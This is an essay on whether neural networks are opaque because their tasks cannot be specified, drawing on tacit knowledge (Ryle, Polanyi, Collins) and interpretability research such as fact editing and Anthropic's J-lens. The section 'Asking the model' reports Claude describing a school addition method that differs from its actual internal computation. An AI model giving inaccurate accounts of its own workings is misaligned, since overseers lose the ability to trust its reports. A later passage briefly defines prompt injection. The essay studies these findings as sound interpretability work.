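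The resulting database contains the right move for every position, but people found it hard to turn into rules. A. J. Roycroft, whom Michie and Hayes-Michie call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied the endgame, but a test showed that he had only partly mastered it. The researchers then tried a harder endgame, two bishops against a queen, which has about a hundred million positions. They sent 13 grandmasters one of the longest possible wins and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers to keep their comments private.

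People did learn something from the computer's results. *A Database as a Second* recounts how the grandmasters Timman and Speelman adjourned a game at the 1992 Linares tournament in a position that could lead to the endgame with two bishops against a knight. Timman prepared with the help of published computer analysis and won.

The database is not a learned system, and the method that produced it is simple. A player who consults it is like Beisbart's super-scientist Susan, who knows every step but may still not see why the result comes about. The database's size alone could explain this difficulty.

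Size is a less convincing explanation for the opacity of a small electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) tried to get a chip to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The chip consisted of small cells whose functions and connections a computer could set, and Thompson used a square of 100 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had no clock to time the tones, and each cell reacted within a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat.

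Thompson could state what counted as success in one line:

fitness = 1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of i over the 1 kHz tones) − k₂ × (sum of i over the 10 kHz tones) |

Here i is the output voltage added up over a half-second test tone. Each circuit received five tones of each kind. The constants k₁ and k₂ ensure that a circuit that merely copies its input to its output scores zero.

The process began with 50 random configurations. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it the tones and calculated its fitness. The best configuration went into the next generation unchanged, and offspring of the current configurations filled the other 49 places. Better configurations were more likely to be parents, and each offspring had an average of 2.7 random changes. The best of the original 50 produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After about 4,100 generations the best circuit worked without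 visible faults, and Thompson stopped at 5,000, after two to three weeks.

Thompson then looked for the working parts by holding cells at constant values, a form of ablation. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them constant, and much less well in the case of one cell. Thompson suspected that they acted through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects on their neighbours. When he moved the best configuration to another part of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7%.

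Engineers later explained much of how the circuit works. While the input voltage is high, all activity in the circuit stops. Within 200 billionths of a second after the voltage drops, the output reflects how long it had been high. The engineers worked out how the circuit turns a small difference in its internal state into a steady output, and concluded that the unconnected cells fine-tune delays in nearby wires. They could not identify the physical effect that preserves information about how long the voltage was high. Neither a computer simulation nor a copy made from separate chips worked.

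The comparison with neural networks is limited because the missing piece is in the physics of the chip, whereas a network's printed weights contain everything needed to calculate its output. A closer match is *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026. Some of them find the position of the second-largest number in a list, a task that is easy to specify and program.

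The version for lists of two numbers has 10 parameters and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. ARC explained it fully and derived its error rate from the weights. The version for lists of ten numbers has 432 parameters and is right 95.3% of the time. Its 16 neurons read the list one number at a time. One neuron roughly tracks the largest number before the latest one. Others work with the largest number that remains when a different item is left out. This is useful because removing the largest number makes the second-largest the new largest. The researchers used this idea to construct a network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

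However, they accounted for only five of the trained network's 16 neurons. Most of the others have many more connections, and ARC does not consider the network understood. To meet ARC's standard, researchers have to calculate the network's accuracy by reasoning from its structure, and the result has to be as precise as an estimate made by running the network on random lists with the same amount of computing. ARC has a stricter standard for full understanding.

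The difficulty of understanding this network does not come from a missing specification, whether its 432 parameters count as small or large. If they count as small, the network may be an exception to Søgaard's hypothesis, though Søgaard asks only that experts can say in general why an output follows from an input. If they count as large, networks become hard to understand at a tiny fraction of the size of a modern language model.

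A missing specification is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for opacity. Only the lack of sufficiency counts against the opacity argument, because the argument is only about tasks that people cannot specify. Obscure solutions to exactly specified tasks still show that opacity has other causes, so when a cat recogniser is hard to understand, people cannot assume that the missing specification is the cause.

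### Why the two often go together

A defender of the argument can accept all this and reply that in practice unspecifiable tasks still lead to opaque systems, because they need large models. If a few rules could pick out cats, someone would probably have found them during decades of trying. The failure suggests that recognising cats depends on many small considerations, and a network needs many parameters to take account of them. The joke tree is consistent with this, because it is easy to read and not very good. Søgaard also cites research showing that high performance often requires large models.

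Large networks often have more parameters than they need. Researchers can sometimes remove 19 out of 20 with only a small loss of performance, and can train a small network to imitate a large one. But, as Søgaard notes, a network of a million parameters would still have 50,000 left, far too many for a person to survey. A much simpler summary is easier to follow but tends to be less faithful to what the network does.

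The reply is plausible, but it implies that the missing specification does not itself cause the opacity. A task that depends on many small considerations is hard to specify, and it also needs a large model, which is hard to read because of its size. On this account, the task's complexity causes both problems. This would also explain why the chess endgames are so difficult even though their rules are exact. The defender would then have to show that better tools cannot make large models readable, regardless of whether anyone could have specified their tasks.

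The reply also assumes that people fail to state rules because there are too many of them. This does not fit the experts Michie and Hayes-Michie describe. A program found rules that did the experts' job and that other people could read, so the experts must have had trouble stating theirs for some other reason.

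## Tacit knowledge in people

Experts may struggle to state their rules because stating rules was never part of their skill. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued for this with a story in which a clever chess player tells a weak one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The weak player memorizes them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position on the board.

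Ryle concludes that skill cannot consist in consulting rules, since consulting them well is itself a skill. Someone who has memorised rules can still misapply them. They could also misapply a rule about when to use the others, so they would need another rule for applying that one, and so on forever.

Ryle still holds that principles govern a skilled performance and that it is "always possible in principle, if not in practice" to explain why the performer tends to succeed. For example, people argued soundly before Aristotle wrote down any forms of valid argument, and logicians then stated these forms and taught them to beginners. Ryle objected to saying that people had known the forms "implicitly" all along. But the philosopher Martin Davies later gave tacit knowledge a stricter definition, which *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) applies to language models.

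### The cyclist's rule

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, used the word "tacit" for knowledge that people rely on but cannot put into words. Kambhampati later borrowed his remark that "we can know more than we can tell." In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) gives the example of a cyclist, who may ride perfectly well with no idea, or a completely wrong idea, of how he keeps his balance. Many people, for example, credit the gyroscopic effect, the tendency of a spinning wheel to keep its axis pointing the same way, but Hugh Hunt, an engineer at Cambridge, says bicycle wheels are too light and turn too slowly for that to be right.

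A cyclist who starts to fall to the right steers to the right. The bicycle then follows a curve, which tends to tip the rider back to the left, just as passengers lean left when a car turns right. The two effects balance when

tan θ = v² / (g · r)

where θ is the angle of lean, v the speed, r the radius of the curve and g the strength of gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. At half that speed it is about 7 metres, so a slow rider has to turn four times as sharply. A slightly tighter curve brings the bicycle upright. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gives this relation himself and remarks that nobody learns to ride by memorising it.

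So a physicist can explain how a cyclist balances, even though the cyclist cannot. A performer's inability to state a rule shows only that he has limited insight into his own skill. The opacity argument needs the much stronger claim that nobody can state the rule, and Polanyi does not make that claim about cycling. He writes that "it may be possible to find out" how people keep their balance, and insists only that they can ride without finding out.

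The formula gives the curve that the steering has to produce, but not how the rider senses the lean or moves his arms. Finding a rule that works is easier than finding the rule that a particular person uses. An engineer could build a machine that measures lean and speed and steers by the formula, and it would stay upright even if human riders do something else.

Knowing a rule also doesn't give a person the skill. ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don’t Know Know-How* describes an expert cyclist, Destin, whose friends gave him a bicycle with a gear that turned the front wheel the opposite way from the handlebars. The new rule takes one sentence to state, but he needed eight months of daily practice to ride by it. By then he could no longer ride a normal bicycle, though that ability came back in 15 minutes. Polanyi says that motion studies, which break a skill into separate movements, are similarly incomplete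 because a learner still has to discover the knack of putting the movements together. But the opacity argument is about understanding a system, and people can understand how a cyclist balances without being able to ride.

Polanyi also describes an experiment in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at volunteers and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The volunteers soon anticipated the shocks, but when asked which syllables came before them, they named the wrong ones. The psychologists knew which syllables these were, and Polanyi notes that people could easily observe them once someone had pointed them out.

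In 1962 nobody could state a rule for recognising a face, so this case is closer to recognising cats than riding a bicycle is. British police in Polanyi's day had a file of 550 facial features, from which a witness picked the eyes, lips and chin closest to a suspect's, but the resulting picture was only one clue among others. Polanyi explains both face recognition and cycling by saying that people rely on the details while attending to the whole. That explains why the witness cannot list the details, but it does not show that another person could never find them.

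### Three obstacles to putting knowledge into words

The sociologist Harry Collins, who spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge by what keeps people from stating it.

Relational tacit knowledge consists of things that people could describe if somebody made the effort, according to a summary of Collins's book at Chicago Reference. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give the example of an early type of gas laser. Its circuit diagram included a capacitor, which stores electric charge and was about the size of a car battery. Builders who worked from the diagram naturally stood the capacitor on the bench, and their lasers failed. Builders who had spent time with a successful group copied its practice of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode. This kept the connecting wire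 short, and a long wire would have resisted sudden changes in current. Some builders did this without knowing the reason, which became widely understood only later. Any one piece of this knowledge can become explicit in this way, but Collins and Thorne expect new pieces to keep appearing as science advances.

Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge in the body, such as a cyclist's balance. Collins thinks people can in principle make this explicit too, because the body is a physical mechanism. *The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026) reports that he even counts building a machine with the same skill as making the knowledge explicit, since people can then say how the machine's parts work together. People can do so if an engineer wrote the machine's steering formula, but if the engineer trained a network to steer, they would have the machine but not yet the explanation.

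Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society rather than to any one person. Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge* uses the bicycle example again to distinguish it from somatic knowledge. Balancing takes somatic knowledge, but riding in traffic also requires understanding unspoken conventions among road users. Collins holds that nobody can yet make collective tacit knowledge explicit. The conventions change with the situation, no individual controls them, and people do not know in detail how they learn them.

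Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor from outside the mainstream criticized their standard method. One of them praised its clear text and figures, yet they chose not to pursue it. Their reasons included that the journal and author were unknown and that the paper came from a small circle of writers who mostly cited each other. Someone could turn the last reason into a formula, but Collins and Thorne doubt that anyone could say how much self-citation is too much, and they point out that their own paper cites Collins a great deal.

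### Interviewing the experts

Early AI researchers tried to put human skills into computers as written rules. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this would fail for much the same reason that Ryle's weak chess player fails. A rule such as "slow down on a wet road" applies only in some circumstances. To recognise those circumstances, the computer needs more rules, which have exceptions of their own. According to Lowney, Dreyfus claimed that computers could never drive cars because driving depends on skills that nobody could spell out as instructions.

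Self-driving cars now take people through traffic. Dreyfus had good reason to doubt that anyone could write out all the rules, but he was wrong to think a computer would need them written out.

The engineers who built expert systems ran into the difficulty he described. They and later researchers interviewed specialists, had them think aloud while working, or had them draw maps of how their concepts were connected. All these methods depend on specialists' ability to describe their own reasoning. Michie and Hayes-Michie found that specialists tended to overrate that ability.

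Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested whether an outsider who studies what experts do can explain their thinking better than they can. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert maths tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide for responding to children's mistakes. Cho and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o 320 tutoring conversations, each with a novice's and an expert's reply to a mistake, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. They then recruited people who had never tutored maths, gave most of them a guide, and had them all reply to new mistakes.

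People without a guide scored about 0.84 points below the experts on a ten-point scale. The gap was 0.43 points with the guide from the interviews, and it disappeared with the model's guide. The scores also came from GPT-4o, although the researchers checked its criteria against the ratings of experienced tutors. The model's guide had a clear advantage only in how caring the replies were, not in how useful. Its advice was to begin by acknowledging the child's effort and end with encouragement, while the experts' guide listed encouragement as one option among ten.

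The experts had apparently left out something they regularly did, and an outside observer could state it in one plain sentence. However, the guide does not necessarily describe how the experts think. The replies GPT-4o wrote using its own guide scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' replies, so the guide cannot be a simple record of expert practice. Like the cyclist's formula, it may be a rule that works but that the experts do not use.

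### Polanyi's paradox and Polanyi's revenge

The economist David Autor relied heavily on Polanyi in a 2014 paper on computers and jobs, according to One Percent Rule's *In Praise of Tacit Knowledge*. Autor used the term "Polanyi's paradox" for the difficulty programmers have in automating tasks that people do without knowing the rules. Machine learning offered a way around this difficulty.

In the essay for Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati uses the term "Polanyi's revenge" to describe how AI developers, having learned to build systems without explicit knowledge when none was available, began to ignore it even when it was plentiful. The essay mentions anecdotal reports of companies that turn their written operating procedures into training data so that a system can learn the procedures from the data. Kambhampati compares this to joining a company, refusing all advice on how it does things,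 and insisting on working everything out by watching.

Kambhampati wants developers to give systems explicit knowledge wherever it exists, but accepts that this did not work for tasks such as recognising faces. The opacity argument still needs an answer for those tasks.

### Whether a machine needs the rule that people cannot state

Tacit knowledge gives only weak support to the second premise of the opacity argument. People recognise faces by a rule they cannot state, but it does not follow that a machine that recognises faces must also use a rule that people cannot state. Other people may be able to state the rule, as with the cyclist, and the machine may do the task another way. Chess masters often cannot say how they see that a move is good, but Deep Blue beat one of them with search and mostly hand-written rules.

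Learned systems can also reach human answers by a different route. Collins and Thorne argue that language models use statistical patterns in what people have already written. In April 2025 they tested 20 AI systems on a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a car is in one of three boxes and goats are in the other two. A contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to show a goat. Switching to box B raises the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3.

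Collins and Thorne set the Monty Hall puzzle after an apocalypse. All 20 systems still recommended switching. The ten people whose answers the researchers counted all considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat. On the ordinary puzzle, the people and the systems would have given the same answer, which would have hidden the difference in how they reached it.

Collins and Thorne expected later models to handle their version, since people would by then have written about it. Their broader claim, that language models fail when a question is new to the written record, has not held up well. In July 2026 mathematicians learned that someone had used an AI model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known open problem in algebra. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) notes that a brief calculation is enough to check it.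 The models can evidently do more than repeat published solutions, but that doesn't mean they work as people do.

A defender of the second premise can make the weaker claim that nobody had written down the machine's method beforehand, or a programmer would have used it. This is usually true, but a method may be unwritten only because nobody thought of it. For example, a network might classify moles by the ink on the surrounding skin, a rule anyone can understand at once. The third premise is about rules that people cannot grasp. People's failure to describe their own skills doesn't show that a machine uses such rules, so researchers have to look inside the machine.

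### Replies from Polanyi's followers and from Collins

Lowney, who defends Polanyi's philosophy, expects that looking inside a neural network will never be enough to understand it. In Polanyi's account, a detail stops working as a clue when a person attends to it directly. Someone who says "table" twenty times while listening to the sound soon loses the meaning of the word. Lowney sees a similar structure in neural networks, whose middle layers combine inputs into a result with a meaning that none of the inputs has alone. A description of those layers in human concepts is only approximate and needs amending whenever an exception turns up, while a description of the physical process leaves out the meaning.

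But Lowney says steam engines are irreducible in the same way. A complete physical description of one would not reveal whether it was working or broken, because that depends on what an engine is for. Engineers still understand steam engines, so a thing can be irreducible in this sense without being opaque. Hand-written programs would be irreducible too. The point about exceptions is a more serious problem for explanation, but researchers can test it by counting how often a description of a particular network is wrong.

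Polanyi's observation about attention applies to the performer. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers may stumble, but someone else can film them without making him stumble, and a researcher can likewise record a network's activations without disrupting it. In *Knowing your robot*, Héder also starts from Polanyi and attributes tacit knowledge to robots, but he stresses that people can take an AI system apart, reassemble it and slow it down for study.

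Chuma and colleagues distinguish tacit knowledge that a new question can bring out from tacit knowledge that disappears once someone makes it explicit. Their example of the second kind is a computer memory they designed. Two of them work for a company that sells it. The memory can keep an exact record of every path through its data or rank the paths by confidence, but it cannot do both fully. They prove this trade-off for their design, but not for trained networks.

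Their discussion of AI systems that prove theorems is more directly relevant to the second premise. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had answered Polanyi by arguing that a problem-solver needs only a way to generate possible solutions and a test to recognise a correct one. He also claimed that rules of thumb people could state would guide the search. In AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, a trained network proposes steps and a proof checker tests the result. Chuma and colleagues think that such systems support Simon's claim about generating and testing, but not the one about rules of thumb. The knowledge that guides the search is in the network's weights, and nobody can state it.

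A network that finds proofs is better evidence for the premise than face recognition, because the proof checker prevents it from succeeding by a faulty shortcut. People can specify exactly what counts as a proof, but nobody has yet stated the procedure the network uses to find one. This doesn't show that the procedure can't be stated.

A language model learns from the writing of a whole society, so its task involves what Collins calls collective knowledge. If the conventions of a language keep changing and no individual decides them, nobody can write a final definition of correct usage, which makes the task hard to specify. But Collins does not think this makes networks inexplicable. In a passage that Lowney quotes, he puts them on a level with "cats and dogs—or trees and sieves for that matter". A network's weights stay the same after training even as the society's conventions change, so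 researchers have a fixed object to study. They also often belong to the society whose conventions the network learned.

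## Tacit knowledge in neural networks

A rule can describe everything a network does without being the rule the network uses. Suppose a network correctly sorts photographs in which every cat has pointed ears and slit pupils, and every dog has floppy ears and round pupils. Its answers fit a rule about ears and a rule about pupils equally well. Céline Budding uses an example like this in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* to explain what Martin Davies meant by tacit knowledge.

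In the weakest sense, a system knows every rule that its behaviour conforms to, so this network knows both rules. In the strongest sense, a system knows a rule only if it contains the rule as a written statement and looks it up, as expert systems do. Davies proposed a sense between these two in 1990. On his account, a system tacitly knows a rule if nobody has written the rule into it, but something inside it corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour that the rule describes.

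Davies was partly answering the philosopher W. V. Quine. The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued that speakers follow grammatical rules they cannot state. Quine asked how anyone could tell which rules a speaker follows if several sets of rules fit the speaker's sentences. Davies proposed looking at the causes inside the speaker.

### Davies's three conditions

Budding illustrates Davies's conditions with a small network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin". It completes both "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to" with "Paris".

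Davies first requires a semantic description, which means that the inputs and outputs have to stand for something. Sentences and city names do.

His main condition is causal systematicity, which requires inputs with a common meaning to pass through a common mechanism. For example, one part of the network would produce the answer to every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and another part would handle the Brandenburg Gate. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would give the same answers but fail this condition. Researchers can tell the two networks apart by intervening, because altering the common mechanism changes all the answers about the Eiffel Tower, while altering one memorised sentence changes only that answer.

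The remaining condition, syntactic structure, requires the inputs to share some physical property that sends them to the common mechanism, such as a unit that is active whenever a sentence mentions the Eiffel Tower. "Syntactic" does not refer to grammar here.

Davies thought neural networks fail this last condition. In a conventional program, the symbol for coffee is the same wherever it occurs. A network represents coffee as a pattern of activity across many units, and that pattern differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns have no property in common, nothing guarantees that the network processes them in the same way.

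If Davies was right, a network's behaviour could fit a rule even though nothing inside the network corresponded to it. Researchers who looked for the rule inside such a network would fail, however good their tools were.

### Editing a fact

Budding replies that Davies asked for too much. Language models turn each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that inputs don't need to share an identical property if their embeddings are close enough for the network to treat them alike.

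Her evidence that networks do treat them alike comes from a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They disturbed the model's activations until it no longer correctly completed a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought the right answer back. MLP layers in the middle of the network were important. Meng and colleagues suggested that these layers work like a reference book, using a landmark's name to look up what the network has learned about it.

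They then changed the weights of one such layer so that "Eiffel Tower" would bring up Rome. The edited network usually also gave the new city for paraphrases of the sentence, while its answers about unrelated things mostly stayed the same. Budding also describes an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, after which the network wrote that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate. A network that had memorised its sentences one by one would not carry an edit over to other sentences in this way.

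The evidence has gaps, several of which Budding acknowledges. Some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases, and some changed unrelated answers. One possible reason is that the same neurons take part in many computations, so the mechanism for one fact is not cleanly separate from the mechanisms for other facts.

A more serious objection comes from Peter Hase and colleagues, who repeated the experiment in 2023 and found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits where the tracing method had located the fact. An edit can change a network's answers about the Eiffel Tower without touching the place where the network stores the fact, so a successful edit does not show where the fact is stored.

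Budding's weaker version of syntactic structure also proves little by itself, because a network that memorises sentences could still have similar embeddings for similar words. The claim that one mechanism handles them all therefore depends on the editing results, which she calls preliminary.

Even if she is right, the example has little bearing on the opacity argument's third premise, because that premise concerns rules people could not state, and anyone can state that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

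### Hard to find or impossible to describe

Budding's distinction between two senses of "tacit" is more useful here. Knowledge is tacit in an epistemic sense if people have to do a lot of work to find it. For example, if researchers need special tools to discover how a network matches verbs to their subjects, but can then describe the rule, the rule was tacit only in this sense. Knowledge is tacit in a metaphysical sense if some structure in the network guides its behaviour but nobody could say, even in principle, what the structure means.

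The opacity argument needs the metaphysical sense, because a rule that is only hard to find is not opaque by nature.

Budding adds that even the metaphysical sense depends partly on who is describing the network. Scientific terms may still describe a structure that nobody can describe in everyday words. A defender of the argument therefore has to show that people could not acquire concepts that match a network's rules, not just that their current concepts don't match.

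### Asking the model

Michael Polanyi's example of tacit knowledge is a cyclist who can keep his balance but cannot say how. Unlike a neural network that only recognises cats, a language model can be asked how it works.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude how it had added two numbers. Claude described the method children learn at school, including carrying the one, but its internal computation was different. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache cite this result as evidence that a model's report "has little to do with how it actually attained the result".

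Claude's explanation of how it adds probably differs from its actual calculation because it learned the two from different material. Many people have written down the school method, so a model trained on their writing can repeat it. Nothing in that training forces the explanation to match the model's own calculation.

Dehaene and Naccache point out that people have a similar problem. Introspection works mainly for slow, step-by-step thinking, and people often make up explanations for the rest. In one experiment, volunteers failed to notice that the result they were given did not match the choice they had made.

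The researchers found out how Claude adds by studying its internals, even though Claude's own account of its method was mistaken. An outside observer may thus be able to discover how a network works even when the network cannot explain it, so a network's failure to state a rule is no evidence that people cannot grasp the rule.

### How the Jacobian lens works

Some of a model's statements about itself have a basis in fact. In July 2026 a team led by Lindsey tried to identify which of its internal representations a model can put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced a method called the Jacobian lens.

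The method starts from the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token. A small change to one of these numbers at a middle layer changes the numbers at the end of the network, both for that token and for later ones. If raising a number by 0.01 raises a number at the end by 0.03, the rate of change is 3. A Jacobian is a table of such rates for every pair of numbers. The researchers calculated these tables for 1,000 pieces of text, each 128 tokens long, and averaged them:

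J = average of ∂(stream at the end, token t′) / ∂(stream at layer ℓ, token t)

where t′ is the same token as t or a later one. Every layer ℓ has its own J. To read an activation h at that layer, the researchers multiply it by J and then apply the model's own final step:

scores = W · norm(J · h)

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, and W is the table that the model itself uses to turn the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The activation tends to make the model output the tokens with the highest scores, either immediately or later.

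In a text about counting legs, a representation of a spider may lead the model to output "eight". Averaging over 1,000 unrelated texts mostly cancels out such special uses and leaves the general tendency to output "spider".

The lens gives each vocabulary token its own direction in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the activations that are sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

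### Swapping a spider for an ant

Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detects it in the model's middle layers.

To test whether the model uses this representation, the researchers swapped it for another. For example, if an activation contained 5 units of the "spider" direction and 1 unit of the "ant" direction, they would change these amounts to 1 and 5 and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. After the swap, the model answered 6, the number of legs on an ant.

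Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with 50 questions that require an unspoken intermediate step. The swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and in the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals worked earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number. If the "spider" direction simply contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should work at the same layers.

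Another test comes closer to meeting Davies's condition. The researchers replaced the direction for France with the one for China, in the same way each time, in questions about the country's capital, language and continent. The model answered all of them for China, so a single representation was a common cause of its answers to different questions. The direction was also the same in every sentence, whereas Davies had expected the pattern to vary with the context. However, his condition was about the inputs, and the lens finds such directions only further into the network. Across countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

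### What the model can report and what it only uses

Only a small part of a representation seems to be available for report. The researchers recorded the model's activations for various concepts and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance across concepts. The researchers then asked the model to think of something, for example a sport, and name it. Swapping in the inside part of a different concept brought the new word into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the much larger outside part. The 5% effect disappeared when the researchers kept the new concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

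In a related experiment, researchers planted a concept such as lightning in the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an implanted thought. The model named the concept in most trials, so its reports about its own state can be accurate, at least when that state is in the J-space.

The model also uses information that it does not need the J-space to use. In one test it read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French":

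| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (a French sentence had been added) | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar for eight passages. The model could no longer correctly name the language it was reading, but it could still write in that language.

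Line length is an even closer parallel to the cyclist's balance. Language models track how many characters are in a line, which helps them predict where the next line break will come. While Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of about the same length, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping the directions that represent numbers did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared and it answered 46. A swap that turned the forties into sixties then changed the answer to 65.

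So the model can use the count without having it in a form it can report, and asking for the count can put it in that form. The cyclist, by contrast, needs a physicist to tell him the rule. But the count is only a quantity, and a model that can report it may still be unable to explain how it arrives at it.

### Taking the J-space away

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space as a whole by removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to say, because they wanted to disturb its reasoning and not just its choice of words.

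Sonnet 4.5 still produced fluent text and did about as well as before at judging whether a review was positive, picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage and answering multiple-choice questions. Its score on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero when the researchers suppressed the widest range of layers. Its scores for translation, analogies, summaries and writing sonnets fell well below those of the smaller, unmodified Haiku 4.5.

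The model's performance on maths problems held up much better when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The researchers think the written steps took over the function of the J-space.

Anthropic's summary for general readers lists recalling simple facts among the things that do not involve the J-space. But in the detailed results, although scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions held up, scores dropped sharply on TriviaQA, where the model has to answer trivia questions in its own words. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot yet predict which tasks need the J-space.

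Suppressing the J-space also changed how models described experiences. When asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, Sonnet 4.5 normally writes about thoughts and feelings, but without the J-space it wrote in a detached, mechanical way. The same happened when it described a stranger opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. The J-space therefore supports writing about thoughts and feelings in general, and the experiment does not show that the model's descriptions of itself are accurate.

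The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations. About 25 of its directions are typically active at once, though many of them correspond to parts of the same idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of the words it had read at any point. Variance does not measure the number of facts or rules, so the 10% figure is not the share of its knowledge that a model can report. The model might also be able to report some of what lies outside the J-space in ways the lens misses.

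### What the lens misses

Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory that inspired the name "global workspace". It holds that people are conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The usual sign of this in people is that they can report the information, and Dehaene and Naccache see the J-space as a close parallel. *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, an essay critical of the work, calls the J-space an "unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness". The opacity argument depends on whether the lens finds representations that the model uses, not on whether Claude is conscious.

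Some independent evidence supports this. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to comment, reproduced several of the findings with colleagues on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda (2026) finds the swaps in multi-step reasoning especially convincing. However, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful attempt on a much older and smaller model. Gurnee and colleagues mostly studied large models and do not know whether small ones have a comparable J-space.

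Nanda considers the lens a noisy approximation that will miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. One reason is that it can only show concepts that have their own token. For example, "prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in text that a model reads, shows up as two separate words. In one test, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and left them out of its answer without comment. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", and a person had to combine these words to infer that the model had probably recognised a trick.

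Nanda's group found a state in Qwen that would be harder to read in English. Qwen's vocabulary includes some whole Chinese phrases as single tokens. On ambiguous text, such as a line of verse that at first looks like prose, the lens showed phrases meaning "what does it mean". When the researchers suppressed the directions for these phrases, the model became worse at identifying what kind of text it was given. The result is preliminary, but it illustrates Budding's point that a state that looks meaningless in one vocabulary may be easy to describe in another.

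Gurnee and colleagues note that the lens also doesn't show how the model connects the words it lists, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight". They can make no sense of some readings.

Nanda says the lens mainly finds the variables a network uses, rather than the algorithm that computes them. For example, when Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. This reveals the order of the steps, but not how the network gets 21 from 4 and 17. To find that out, researchers have to trace the calculation through the network's weights.

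## A network reverse-engineered in full: modular addition

Few calculations inside a network have had as thorough a study as modular addition, the clock arithmetic in which 8 + 7 makes 3.

The same sum works with angles. Each hour on a 12-hour clock is 30 degrees, so 8 is 240 degrees and 7 is 210 degrees. They add up to 450 degrees, and subtracting a full turn of 360 leaves 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock. A programmer would have no reason to use angles, since a computer can divide 15 by 12 and keep the remainder.

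### A network that learned late

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. The network has one attention layer with four heads and one MLP layer with 512 neurons. It receives two numbers and an equals sign, and gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. Each number enters as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 8 comes after 7.

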